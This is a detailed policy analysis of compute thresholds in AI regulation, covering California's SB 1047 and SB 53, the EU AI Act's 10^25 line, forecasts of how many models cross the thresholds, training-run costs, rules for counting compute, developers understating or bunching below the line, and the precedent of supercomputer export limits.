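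Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and did not side with the veto's criticism of them. It advised legislators to decide what a policy should achieve before choosing a threshold to suit it. It also called for a way to update the number and to replace the metric itself if it stopped working.

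Three months after that report, Newsom signed SB 53. Its threshold is also 10^26 operations, and it too misses smaller models and ignores how people use a model, so most of the veto message applies equally to it. It differs mainly in having much lighter duties, with no shutdown requirement, outside audits or bar on release. Newsom may have had political reasons for signing, but his two decisions are consistent with the matching principle, since he rejected a crude measure as a trigger for heavy duties and accepted it for disclosure.

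### Will startups end up paying?

As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies can afford training runs that cross a fixed line. If prices keep falling at the pace Heim and Koessler cite, a run of 10^26 operations that costs $70 million today will cost $7 million in about seven years.

Supporters such as Pistillo and colleagues reply that sparing small developers is one of the main reasons to have a threshold. Transformer argues that measuring danger directly would hurt startups more, because without a first filter every new model would need expensive tests that only the biggest companies could easily pay for. This is a good answer to Newsom's preference for judging actual risks, but it doesn't answer people who want no such rules, since a startup above the line would be better off without them.

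The exemption also lasts only if legislators maintain it. They can raise the line, as Transformer suggests, but cheaper chips don't make a model trained with 10^26 operations any safer. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that a regulator who raises the line to spare small companies accepts more risk to society. Legislators could instead add a financial test. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the RAISE Act originally applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. A startup with one moderately expensive model would have been exempt until its total spending passed $100 million.

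In Europe, fear of burdening local companies nearly stopped the rules for general-purpose models. Taylor Wessing (2024) reports that Germany and Italy opposed stricter regulation in December 2023 and that France tried to block it. The thresholds proposed then ranged from 10^21 to 10^26 operations, according to The Future Society, so it was unclear how large the burden would be. A threshold of 10^21 would have covered models whose training compute cost less than $1,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices.

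The Future Society reports, however, that some European startups and smaller companies worried about exempting general-purpose models. Many European companies build products on other companies' models, which they can't easily check or fix. If the developers of those models have no duties, more of the work and legal risk may fall on the companies using them.

### Open-weight models and research

Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation that compute thresholds could burden open-source projects and miss some high-performing models. Open-weight developers can't control what happens to a model after release, so a law that required them to shut down every copy, or made them liable for anything others did with the model, would in effect prohibit publishing the weights.

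SB 1047 partly allowed for this. Developers would have had to be able to turn off only the models they "directly control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill also set a separate threshold for large modifications, so a company that cheaply adapted an open-weight model would not have created a new covered model. In 2025, New York's legislators went further and left out the shutdown requirement. According to National Law Review, their bill was apparently written to answer specific criticisms of SB 1047.

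The objection is much weaker against the lighter duties. An open-weight developer can report its training compute and test its model before release just as a closed developer can. The objection supports choosing duties that open developers can perform, but it doesn't justify exempting their models from the filter.

Critics also worry that regulating models rather than their uses harms research, because the rules can apply before anyone uses a model. A threshold of 10^26 operations rarely affects universities, and New York's 2025 bill excluded them and other research institutions anyway. A low threshold poses a greater risk to research, as the European Commission recognised when it settled on an indicative threshold of 10^23.

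An academic exemption would not cover researchers at companies. Under SB 1047, they would have had to write a safety protocol before training a large experimental model, even one they never meant to release. That requirement is a burden, but an unreleased model can still be stolen or misused inside the company, so it's reasonable to require some precautions during training.

### The small models that escape

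Newsom was right that some dangerous models may be small, and evidence about biological tools supports him. But abolishing the threshold would not catch those models unless the regulator tested every model. In the example with 200 models, finding the last dangerous one could take another 160 evaluations. At The Future Society's price of about €464,000 for evaluating a model trained with 10^24 operations, that would cost about €74 million. The total would be lower if smaller models were cheaper to test, and it might be worth paying if the missing model were dangerous enough. Otherwise it would be better to address such models in other ways, for example with separate rules for biological tools.

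Newsom seemed to favour regulating risky uses instead. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that if developers are allowed to build dangerous systems unsafely, restrictions on use come too late, because nobody can enforce them on users or on the systems themselves. This argument is convincing for a model that helps someone make a weapon, since a criminal will not obey rules about use. It is much less convincing for hiring or medical software, where the user is usually an identifiable organisation that a regulator can inspect.

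Heim and Koessler would use both approaches. They would apply some rules regardless of compute, including ordinary liability and criminal law, so the developer of a small model could still be sued or prosecuted for harm it caused. The "false sense of security" that Newsom feared is a danger mainly if legislators pass a compute threshold and do nothing about models below it. They need not stop there, since Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks of AI in the same 2024 session.

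## How high the line should be and how many models cross it

A regulator has to examine the models that cross a threshold, so it needs to know how many there will be. That depends on where legislators set the threshold and how long they leave it there. Algorithms, chip prices and society's defences keep changing while the statutory threshold stays the same.

### Lowering the line or raising it

Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, because they let developers build equally capable models with less compute. Most other changes are reasons to raise it. Cheaper computing brings smaller companies above a fixed threshold, and an ability that was dangerous when it was new may be less so once defenders have prepared for it. Regulators also have limited staff, and Erben and colleagues warn that lowering the threshold would greatly increase the number of models to assess.

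Whether to lower or raise the threshold depends on whether the law is meant to cover every model with a given ability or only the current leaders. EU negotiators agreed on the threshold of 10^25 operations in December 2023. By the slowest central estimate of efficiency gains, a developer could now match a model trained with that much compute at that time using about 5 × 10^23 operations. To keep covering models with that ability, the EU would have to lower the threshold to that level.

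To keep catching the leading models, a regulator would have to raise the threshold. The largest known model in December 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, took about 5 × 10^25 operations to train, so the threshold of 10^25 was a fifth of the largest run. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26. Keeping the threshold at a fifth of the largest run would therefore mean raising it to 10^26, which is 200 times the threshold needed to keep catching models with the 2023 level of ability.

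The AI Act's wording favours a threshold that tracks the most advanced models, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with them. Erben and colleagues also prefer this approach. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, since a lower one would cover many older models unless the law exempted those developed before a certain date. They would use other rules to deal with abilities that have spread to smaller models. This is reasonable in the EU, where the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but riskier in California, where SB 53 grants no such power.

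No threshold would work if developers stopped training larger base models and kept improving existing ones with post-training that uses little compute, because capabilities would rise while total training compute hardly changed. Erben and colleagues found no sign of this, though GPT-5 looks like a mild case because it beat GPT-4.5 with probably less training compute.

### How many models are above the lines now

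The most recent count that names the models appears to date from mid-2025. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models, from about a dozen developers, that were trained with at least 10^25 operations. It estimated that two of them, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, exceeded 10^26. Another 22 models were probably below 10^25, but Epoch AI could not rule them out.

Epoch AI looked through recent releases from developers with enough chips, the top of the benchmark rankings, and the most downloaded large models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Where developers had published enough detail, it calculated the compute directly. For many of the others, it estimated compute from test scores, based on how much compute other models with known totals had needed to reach similar scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor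 of 2.2 on average. It counted a base model and its fine-tuned variants as one model.

Epoch AI rated only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. Six models fall between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, so the 30% error that the Commission tolerates could put any of them on either side of the European line.

The number of models above the American threshold of 10^26 is also uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4 ranges from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so Grok-3 is the only model on the list that is clearly above the threshold. The list puts GPT-4.5 below 10^26, at 6.4 × 10^25, but the Epoch AI estimate that Park cites is 3.8 × 10^26, nearly four times the threshold.

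### Forecasts of the count

The number must have grown since mid-2025, but there are only forecasts for later dates. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimate how much compute the world will use for AI each year and then divide it among models of different sizes.

They assume that total AI compute grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of the historical rate, 6.3-fold, and another researcher's forecast of 3.4-fold, with the forecast given three times the weight. They also assume that 40% of the compute goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models and to experiments.

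Next, Kumar and Manning estimate the size of the largest run, which they let vary from 5% to 50% of the year's training compute. At most two developers could train a model that large in a year if it took 50%, and at most twenty if it took 5%. They divide the training compute among smaller models according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest run took about 90% of the compute, and models in the next tenfold band took about 9%. A program then draws models at random from each band until it has used up the compute. They run it 1,000 times with different assumptions.

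The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets. The middle columns count all models released by the end of the year, and the last column counts only that year's releases.

| Year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
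| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

More models cross each fixed compute threshold every year than the year before. When the threshold is set relative to the largest training run, the number crossing it each year stays roughly level because the threshold rises as the largest run grows.

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their ranges. This is weaker evidence for the forecast than they suggest in calling it considerable, because they built the method from data for 2017 to 2023, which include the test years. The year 2024 is a somewhat better check because they left its data out when fitting the method. The method gave 23 models above 10^25 by the end of that year, and Epoch AI had found 24, although Kumar and Manning had fixed the size of the largest 2024 model in advance.

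Chip sales since then are compatible with the forecast. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The 3.4-fold forecast that Kumar and Manning rely on assumed 2.25-fold growth in chip capacity and 1.5-fold growth in the share of that capacity used for AI. Replacing 2.25 with 2.5 gives about 3.8-fold, slightly below the 4.1 they used.

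Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different method. It uses investment in the largest training run to project about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 figure falls to about 10 if investment stalls and rises to about 80 if it booms. Both forecasts use the same Epoch AI database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The database also leaves out many less prominent models, so the counts are more likely to be too low than too high. Erben and colleagues were far less certain, with confidence intervals for the number of models above 10^25 that stretched from 25 to 2,007 for dates between August 2025 and August 2026.

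None of these figures is a count of regulated models. Some developers release models only in China, where neither European nor American thresholds apply. On the other hand, a company that substantially modifies someone else's model may take on duties of its own, but the forecasts don't include such companies.

### What a run at each line costs

The rental cost of a training run follows from the hardware formula:

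cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training. At 40% utilisation it performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour. A run of 10^25 operations therefore takes about 6.9 million chip-hours and a run of 10^26 about 69 million. At $2 an hour, a bulk price from 2024, that comes to $14 million and $139 million. Utilisation makes a large difference:

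| Utilisation | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $28 million | $278 million |
| 40% | $14 million | $139 million |
| 60% | $9 million | $93 million |

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a well-known version of this calculation in 2024 in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* He used the same price and utilisation but assumed 8-bit numbers, which double the chip's speed, so his costs were half as large, at $7 million for 10^25 operations and $69 million for 10^26. He then added 50% for bugs and failed runs, bringing the totals to about $10 million and $104 million. On the older A100 chip, 10^26 operations would have cost $119 million before that allowance.

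Clark thought that very few companies had spent $100 million on a single run but that many had spent more than $10 million, probably including the French company Mistral. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies and systems than it had expected. Epoch AI's count of 33 models fits that prediction, although it is hard to know how many the Act's drafters expected.

Heim and Koessler found that the amount of computing a dollar buys from AI chips doubles every two years. If that continues, a training run of 10^26 operations that cost $139 million in 2024 costs about $70 million in 2026 and will cost about $35 million in 2028. Rental prices also depend on demand, so the fall may be less smooth.

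The largest training runs outgrow a fixed threshold much faster than falling costs bring it within reach of small companies. The cost of a 10^25 FLOP run halves in two years. Epoch AI estimates that the largest runs have grown fivefold a year since 2020, and if that continues, they will grow 25-fold over the same period. For the first few years, then, the main problem with a fixed threshold is that it covers many ordinary models from well-funded developers, and only later that it covers small companies.

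### Fixed, reviewed and relative thresholds

A fixed threshold is the easiest to plan around, since a developer can tell years in advance whether a model will be covered. But it would also cover a growing number of models, according to Kumar and Manning's forecast.

A relative threshold limits the number of models covered by moving with the largest training runs. In Kumar and Manning's version, the regulator notes the largest run at the start of a three-month period, then covers every model trained in that period with at least a tenth as much compute. They expect this to select about 15 models a year. A threshold of about a third of the largest run would select six to eight, and one of about a thirtieth would select 20 to 24. Epoch AI uses a simpler relative rule in its database, labeling a model as frontier if it was among the top ten by training compute when it was released.

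The drawback is that a developer's duties depend on what its competitors do, which is often secret. Until February 2025, the largest run on Epoch AI's list was Gemini Ultra's, so a line set at a tenth of the largest run would have stood at 5 × 10^24. Then xAI released Grok-3, with an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, and the line would have risen to 4.6 × 10^25. A company planning a run of 3 × 10^25 would have been far above the line in January and below it in March, and might already have hired people to meet duties that no longer applied.

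That surprise would have been welcome to the company, because a line tied to the largest run so far can only rise, unless the regulator corrects an estimate. It would have been worse for the regulator, because only six of the 25 models with a numerical estimate on Epoch AI's list reach 4.6 × 10^25. One company's unusually large run could therefore release most of its competitors from their duties. Erben and colleagues add that leading companies could try to influence the line through what they disclose, and that such a rule doesn't account for better algorithms.

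They suggest following the growth trend of several leading models instead, which would reduce the effect of a single run. But projections from a trend can also be wrong. If the largest runs had grown fivefold a year from Gemini Ultra's level in December 2023, they would now take about 6 × 10^27 operations. A line at a tenth of that would be above Grok 4's training compute, so it might cover no publicly known model.

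Under periodic review, the threshold stays fixed until a regulator reviews the evidence and changes it. Developers may time their runs around the reviews, and a regulator that reviews every six months has to allow for compute roughly doubling between reviews. A training run takes two to six months, so the rules could change partway through. To limit this uncertainty, Erben and colleagues propose publishing non-binding ranges for future thresholds. They also mention a minimum time between changes, with an emergency procedure for unexpected breakthroughs.

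A number that the regulator reviews seems the best of the three options. Developers can look it up, and the regulator can consider algorithmic progress, test results and its own workload, which a formula based on the largest run leaves out. But the regulator has to actually carry out the reviews. The AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold but, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, contains no formula for adjusting it automatically.

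### The advice to raise the European line

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. They argue that the current threshold catches too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the Commission should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. They suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year, considering how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved, and how much more efficient algorithms have become. They also lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which would build up knowledge that a committee that met only occasionally would lack. Such a body could also carry out the twice-yearly reviews.

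The Commission's Joint Research Centre published the study with a notice that it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. Its four authors include Heim and Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, so the study shares people and data with much of the other research on thresholds.

On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, a threshold of 10^26 would come close to the target for now. About 24 models would have crossed it by the end of 2026, roughly 17 of them during that year. For the present threshold, the total would be 77, with 32 crossing during the year. By the end of 2027, 47 models would be above 10^26, more than twice the upper end of the target. If the Commission raised the threshold once, the count would therefore stay near the target for a year or two, so the reviews matter more than the new threshold.

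A higher threshold would also miss more models. If Epoch AI's lower estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute is right and GPT-5 used less, a threshold of 10^26 would not have covered GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in August 2025. Erben and colleagues accept some misses because the Commission can still designate a model individually, though it would first have to identify the model.

### The debate in the EU

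In July 2025, days before the duties for general-purpose models took effect, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans for the threshold on 18 September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. The only models from an EU company on Epoch AI's list are Mistral Large and Mistral Large 2, at 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25, and a threshold of 10^26 would exempt both.

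Support for a change extended beyond governments with companies to protect. Bertuzzi also named Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his warnings about advanced AI, among the experts who favoured revising the threshold and adding a way to rebut the presumption based on it. The Act already lets developers do this, so the experts presumably wanted an easier or clearer procedure.

The Commission preferred to change the threshold through its own delegated act rather than through the Digital Omnibus, its wider plan to simplify EU digital law, and the plan it proposed in November 2025 did not include the threshold. Armangau reports in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* that CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the Omnibus had missed the chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold".

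By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although governments and experts had urged it to. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the following months, and treated the threshold as an early test of whether the Commission could keep the law up to date without making it unpredictable. The threshold was still 10^25 in late July 2026, and it is unclear whether the Commission has prepared a change since then.

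## What counts towards the total, and how the line can be avoided

The case for compute thresholds depends on training compute being easy to calculate, possible for outsiders to check, and hard to reduce without weakening the model. The extent to which it meets these conditions depends on which operations count towards the total. Two developers with identical records could report totals on opposite sides of 10^25 operations if they read the rules differently.

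### What the laws add up

Article 51 of the AI Act mentions only the cumulative computation used for training. Recital 111, an explanatory passage on the European Commission's website, counts computation for all activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material that a model produced. A broad reading could also cover the experiments a company runs before it chooses a training method.

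The European Commission narrowed this in its July 2025 guidelines. Developers should generally count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. They can leave out failed experiments, research that only taught their staff something, safety tests, and the training of helper models, such as one that scores answers during post-training. If a small model learns from the output of a larger "parent" model, the computation that trained the parent doesn't count. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only computation that directly updates the parameters. A developer checking its model against the 10^23 line therefore uses a narrower total than one checking against 10^25.

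According to Orrick's summary, California's SB 53 counts compute from later training as well as from the original run. The act doesn't mention synthetic data or failed experiments, so a developer near 10^26 operations has to decide for itself whether to count the compute used for them.

The last column of this table gives the rules that Erben and colleagues proposed in their study for the Joint Research Centre.

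| Computation | Recital 111 | Commission guidelines | SB 53 | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Later training by the developer | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts, though small steps need no detailed tracking |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts | Counts if the data are not public | Not mentioned | Doesn't count if other models could use the data |
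| Failed experiments | Not mentioned | Don't count | Not mentioned | Don't count |
| Merged models | Not mentioned | Training of all the combined parameters counts | Not mentioned | Shared training counts once, plus each model's own |

These differences can determine whether a model crosses the line. Suppose that Larch, the imaginary Canadian developer, cuts its fine-tuning to 5 × 10^23 operations. With 9.0 × 10^24 for pre-training, its total is 9.5 × 10^24, just below the European line. Larch also uses a 100-billion-parameter model to generate 10 trillion tokens of training text, and keeps the best tenth. Generating text requires only forward passes, at about two operations per parameter per token, so this takes another 2 × 10^24 operations.

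The Commission counts the discarded text as well as the text Larch kept, because Larch needed all of it to find the best tenth. The total is therefore 1.15 × 10^25, and Larch must notify the Commission. If the Commission counted only the text Larch kept, the total would be 9.7 × 10^24. Under the proposal by Erben and colleagues, it would stay at 9.5 × 10^24.

### A test based on what the computation does

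Erben and colleagues wanted a definition that would still work when training methods change. They count the computation in any step of training that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state.

AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows why Erben and colleagues ask about the computation used to produce training material. The program used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it, so a count limited to parameter updates would miss more than 99% of that computation. Erben and colleagues would count the search too, because the games were useful mainly to the version of the program that played them.

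They would also let developers skip detailed tracking of minor steps that together use less than 20% of the total, since thresholds usually differ by factors of ten. This is sensible for most models but risky for those near the line. A developer that tracked 8.5 × 10^24 operations and left out the other 20% would have a true total of about 1.06 × 10^25. The regulator could still ask for the figures for any step.

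### The Tülu example

The Allen Institute for AI made Tülu 405B by training Llama 3.1 405B further. In one step, its researchers taught the model which answers people would prefer. They collected answers to a set of prompts from several models, had another capable model grade them, and paired useful answers with less useful ones. They then trained the model to favour the more useful answer in each pair, using a frozen earlier copy of the model as a reference.

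Erben and colleagues count six operations per parameter per token for the training. They add two for running the frozen copy, because its output is no use for training any other model. With about 150 million tokens, the total is:

8 × (405 × 10^9) × (150 × 10^6) ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOP

The preference step took about 1/80,000 of the base model's 4 × 10^25 operations, not counting the work of collecting and grading the answers, which other developers could reuse. It still raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues call this a marginal gain, but warn that steps that use so little compute can greatly improve particular abilities that matter for systemic risk. Such a step is too small to show up in the total under any counting rule, so a regulator has to ask about it or test the model.

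### The dispute over synthetic data

Erben and colleagues acknowledge that Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation as counting towards the total, but they recommend leaving out most of the compute used for it, because a developer can store the data, sell them or use them to train a different model, much as it can with text written by people. An auditor also can't easily tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text or which model generated it. UltraFeedback, a public set of preference data, drew on 17 models, and many of their developers have not disclosed their compute.

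Another objection is that the compute needed to produce a synthetic example depends on how many rejected attempts came before it. The Commission counts every attempt, which works if the developer generated the data and kept records, but less well if it bought private data from another company. The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish them from other public data. This is practical, but it means that two equally capable models can have different legal totals depending on whether their synthetic data are public.

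The Commission's rule is harder to apply than the one Erben and colleagues propose, but it is much closer to what the legislators wrote. If developers use more of their compute to generate data, a total that left this out would also become a poorer indicator of what a model can do.

### When a modified model gets a new provider

Many companies fine-tune models that someone else trained, and the AI Act doesn't specify when such a company becomes the provider of the modified model. The European Commission's guidelines set an indicative threshold of one-third of the original model's training compute. A company that uses more than that to modify a model probably becomes the provider of the modified version.

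One-third of the training compute for Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. The preference step for Tülu used about 1/25,000 of that, so that step alone would not have made the Allen Institute a provider. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the line and says the rule is mainly for the future.

The European rule uses a fraction of the original model's training compute because a larger model needs more compute to learn from the same amount of new data. California's vetoed SB 1047 used a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. The two thresholds are nearly equal if the original model was trained with 10^26 operations, but the European one would be more than five times higher if it was trained with 5 × 10^26.

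If a company doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the line at one-third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model has systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10^22 if it doesn't. A developer that keeps its compute figure secret can therefore bring more modifiers under the rules. For example, if the original model took 10^26 operations, a modifier who didn't know that would reach the line with a tenth of the compute it would otherwise take.

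A new provider's documentation, copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the modification. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities too, so its new provider must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties.

The rule leaves it unclear who would have to notify the Commission when a second company's training takes a model above 10^25 operations but adds less than a third of the original compute. For example, one company might train a model with 8.0 × 10^24 operations and another might add 2.5 × 10^24. The one-third line is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat the second company as the provider if its modification had significantly changed the model.

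### Dividing the work

A law that applies its threshold to each piece of work separately can miss a large project split across several companies or models. The American cloud rule under Executive Order 14110 had this weakness because of its single-cluster condition. The usual legal remedy is aggregation, or adding related pieces together.

The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main pre-training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the compute total doesn't restart with each new version. This includes work that another company does on the provider's behalf. If several organisations develop a model together, the one coordinating the work is usually the provider.

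SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's own. The text in AGORA defines affiliates by direct or indirect control, so moving a laboratory into a subsidiary would not change the total.

Aggregation is harder when a developer builds one model out of several. If ten models each took 10^25 operations, the Commission's rule on combined parameters gives a total of 10^26. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model when a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from existing ones, because combining models doesn't necessarily create new abilities. They admit that this could hide compute, and they would change the rule if developers exploited it. The Commission's rule is harder to evade, but its total may exaggerate what the combined model can do.

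Neither approach adds up the training compute of separate models when a product only chooses between them. Erben and colleagues think such a group can rarely do much more than its best member. Hooker's objection that risk depends on the whole system is strongest here, because each model's compute is a poor measure of how well the models work together.

### Understating the total

The Commission accepts a single estimate with a 30% margin, but Erben and colleagues would require two, one based on hardware and one based on parameters. In 23 comparisons, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten, or a clear conflict with other information from the developer, as evidence of non-compliance.

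This would catch gross understatement but not a small one near the line. If a developer's true total were 1.1 × 10^25 and it reported 9 × 10^24, the report would be within the 30% margin. Near the line, the result can also depend on how estimates are averaged. Erben and colleagues recommend the geometric mean in their main text and the harmonic mean in an annex. If the two estimates were 7.1 × 10^24 and 1.42 × 10^25, the geometric mean would be just above the European line and the harmonic mean about 5% below it.

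A regulator could look for further evidence in energy use or cloud companies' records, but about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so European authorities would need other governments or the companies to cooperate. Erben and colleagues also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Such performance can only raise suspicion, because efficiency varies so much between models.

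Employees may know what is missing from the records. Under Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the Act, and SB 53 has its own protections for employees. These protections matter most when a developer deliberately understates its compute, since someone has to prepare the false figure and could report it.

The European Commission can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By The Future Society's partial estimate, compliance at 10^25 operations costs about €1 million, so a 7% chance of paying a €15 million fine would be enough to cancel the saving from avoiding compliance.

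### Stopping just below the line

A developer that actually stops at 9 × 10^24 operations breaks no rule. Legislators can only respond by reducing the incentive to stop or by giving a regulator power to cover the model anyway. The Commission can do this by designating individual models. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that legislators replaced this power with annual recommendations to the Legislature, partly to address opposition.

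Economists call an unusual cluster just below a regulatory line "bunching", and they have measured it in other fields. In France, for example, many labour laws begin to apply at 50 employees. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used French data from 1995 to 2007 and found more firms than this pattern predicts just below 50 employees, and fewer above.

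From the size of this distortion, they estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss at 3.4% of GDP with the wage rigidity typical of France, and 0.9% if wages could fall freely. These estimates depend on their economic model, but the cluster is directly visible in the data.

Nobody appears to have shown bunching among AI models. Epoch AI's count from mid-2025 includes too few models for a test like the French one, and many of its compute estimates are rough enough to hide any cluster. Companies had also planned most of those models before the European duties took effect in August 2025.

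The Commission could itself check whether models bunch just below the line. Developers of general-purpose models below it don't have to notify the Commission, but unless they have the open-source exemption, they must record their training compute and provide the figure on request. Any bunching will probably be among smaller developers. Compliance costs are a noticeable share of the cost of a training run at 10^25 operations, but a company competing for the lead has little reason to give up most of its compute to avoid them.

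### Why efficiency is different

If a developer finds a better algorithm and trains an equally capable model with half the compute, its total is accurate and it hasn't evaded the rule, but the threshold becomes less informative. Aggregation rules and audits can't fix that, so the regulator has to change the threshold or use another measure. OpenAI's probable reduction in training compute for GPT-5 seems to have been of this kind.

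The two can still be hard to separate, because a threshold gives developers another reason to save compute. Erben and colleagues warn that it could steer research towards methods that need less compute and away from compute-intensive ones that might be valuable later. The counting rules add to this effect, because under the Commission's guidelines, experiments that lead to a more efficient method don't count, however much compute they use, while the training run that uses the method has a lower total.

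Learning from a parent model is the hardest case for the claim that less compute means a weaker model. The smaller model's compute total can be accurate and still low, even though some of its ability comes from the parent's much larger training run. Including the parent's compute would count the same operations for every model that learned from it, and a developer using another company's closed model may not know how much compute the parent used. A regulator concerned about such a model has to assess its capabilities directly.

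## Lessons from export controls, finance, platforms and environmental law

The United States began using computing power to limit supercomputer exports more than thirty years before the AI Act. Officials had to revise the limit repeatedly and eventually replaced the metric it was based on. Bank supervision, platform regulation and environmental law also use simple numerical thresholds to determine who or what gets closer scrutiny.

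### The supercomputer limit

In 1984 the United States and Japan, then the main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their exports. They worked from a list of about ten machines but never published the terms, and manufacturers came to see licensing decisions as arbitrary. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the Commerce and Defense departments, describes the move to a public threshold. In 1991 the two governments defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

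MTOPS measures the theoretical speed of a single machine, so it is closer to the cluster limit in Executive Order 14110 than to a training threshold. The formula combines floating-point arithmetic with other operations and adjusts for the length of the numbers the processor handles.

Export limits also differ in legal effect from the AI thresholds now in force. An export limit controls a product, which the seller needs a licence to ship. The AI thresholds determine which developers have duties, and developers that carry out those duties are free to train and sell their models.

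In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Buyers in tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. Tier 2 countries, including many in Latin America and Africa, had a limit of 10,000 MTOPS. In tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Israel, the limit was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. The rules essentially prohibited exports to tier 4 countries such as Iran and Libya.

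The table shows the limit for civilian buyers in tier 3, with dates from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). The tiers did not yet exist in 1992 and 1994, so the figures for those years come from the general definition of a supercomputer.

| Announced or adopted | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
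| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000, now also for military buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The export-control limit on computer performance rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. McLoughlin and Fergusson say that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 limit, many of them would have needed a licence for export to Russia.

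### Between what anyone can buy and what a weapon needs

Goodman and colleagues based the case for export controls on three premises. The first is that some problems very important to national security can't be solved well without high-performance computers. The second is that some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on those problems. The third is that governments can effectively control the computers.

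From these premises they derived a test for the threshold. It had to be above the speed of computers whose spread governments could not control because makers sold them in large numbers through many dealers. It also had to be below the speed that important military uses required. If computers that were widely available became fast enough for those uses, no threshold would pass the test.

In mid-1995 Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They found a group of weapons research uses starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and a group of military operations, including battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, starting at about 10,000. That left room for a threshold, but they expected the lower bound to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000, above the starting points of both groups, before the end of the decade.

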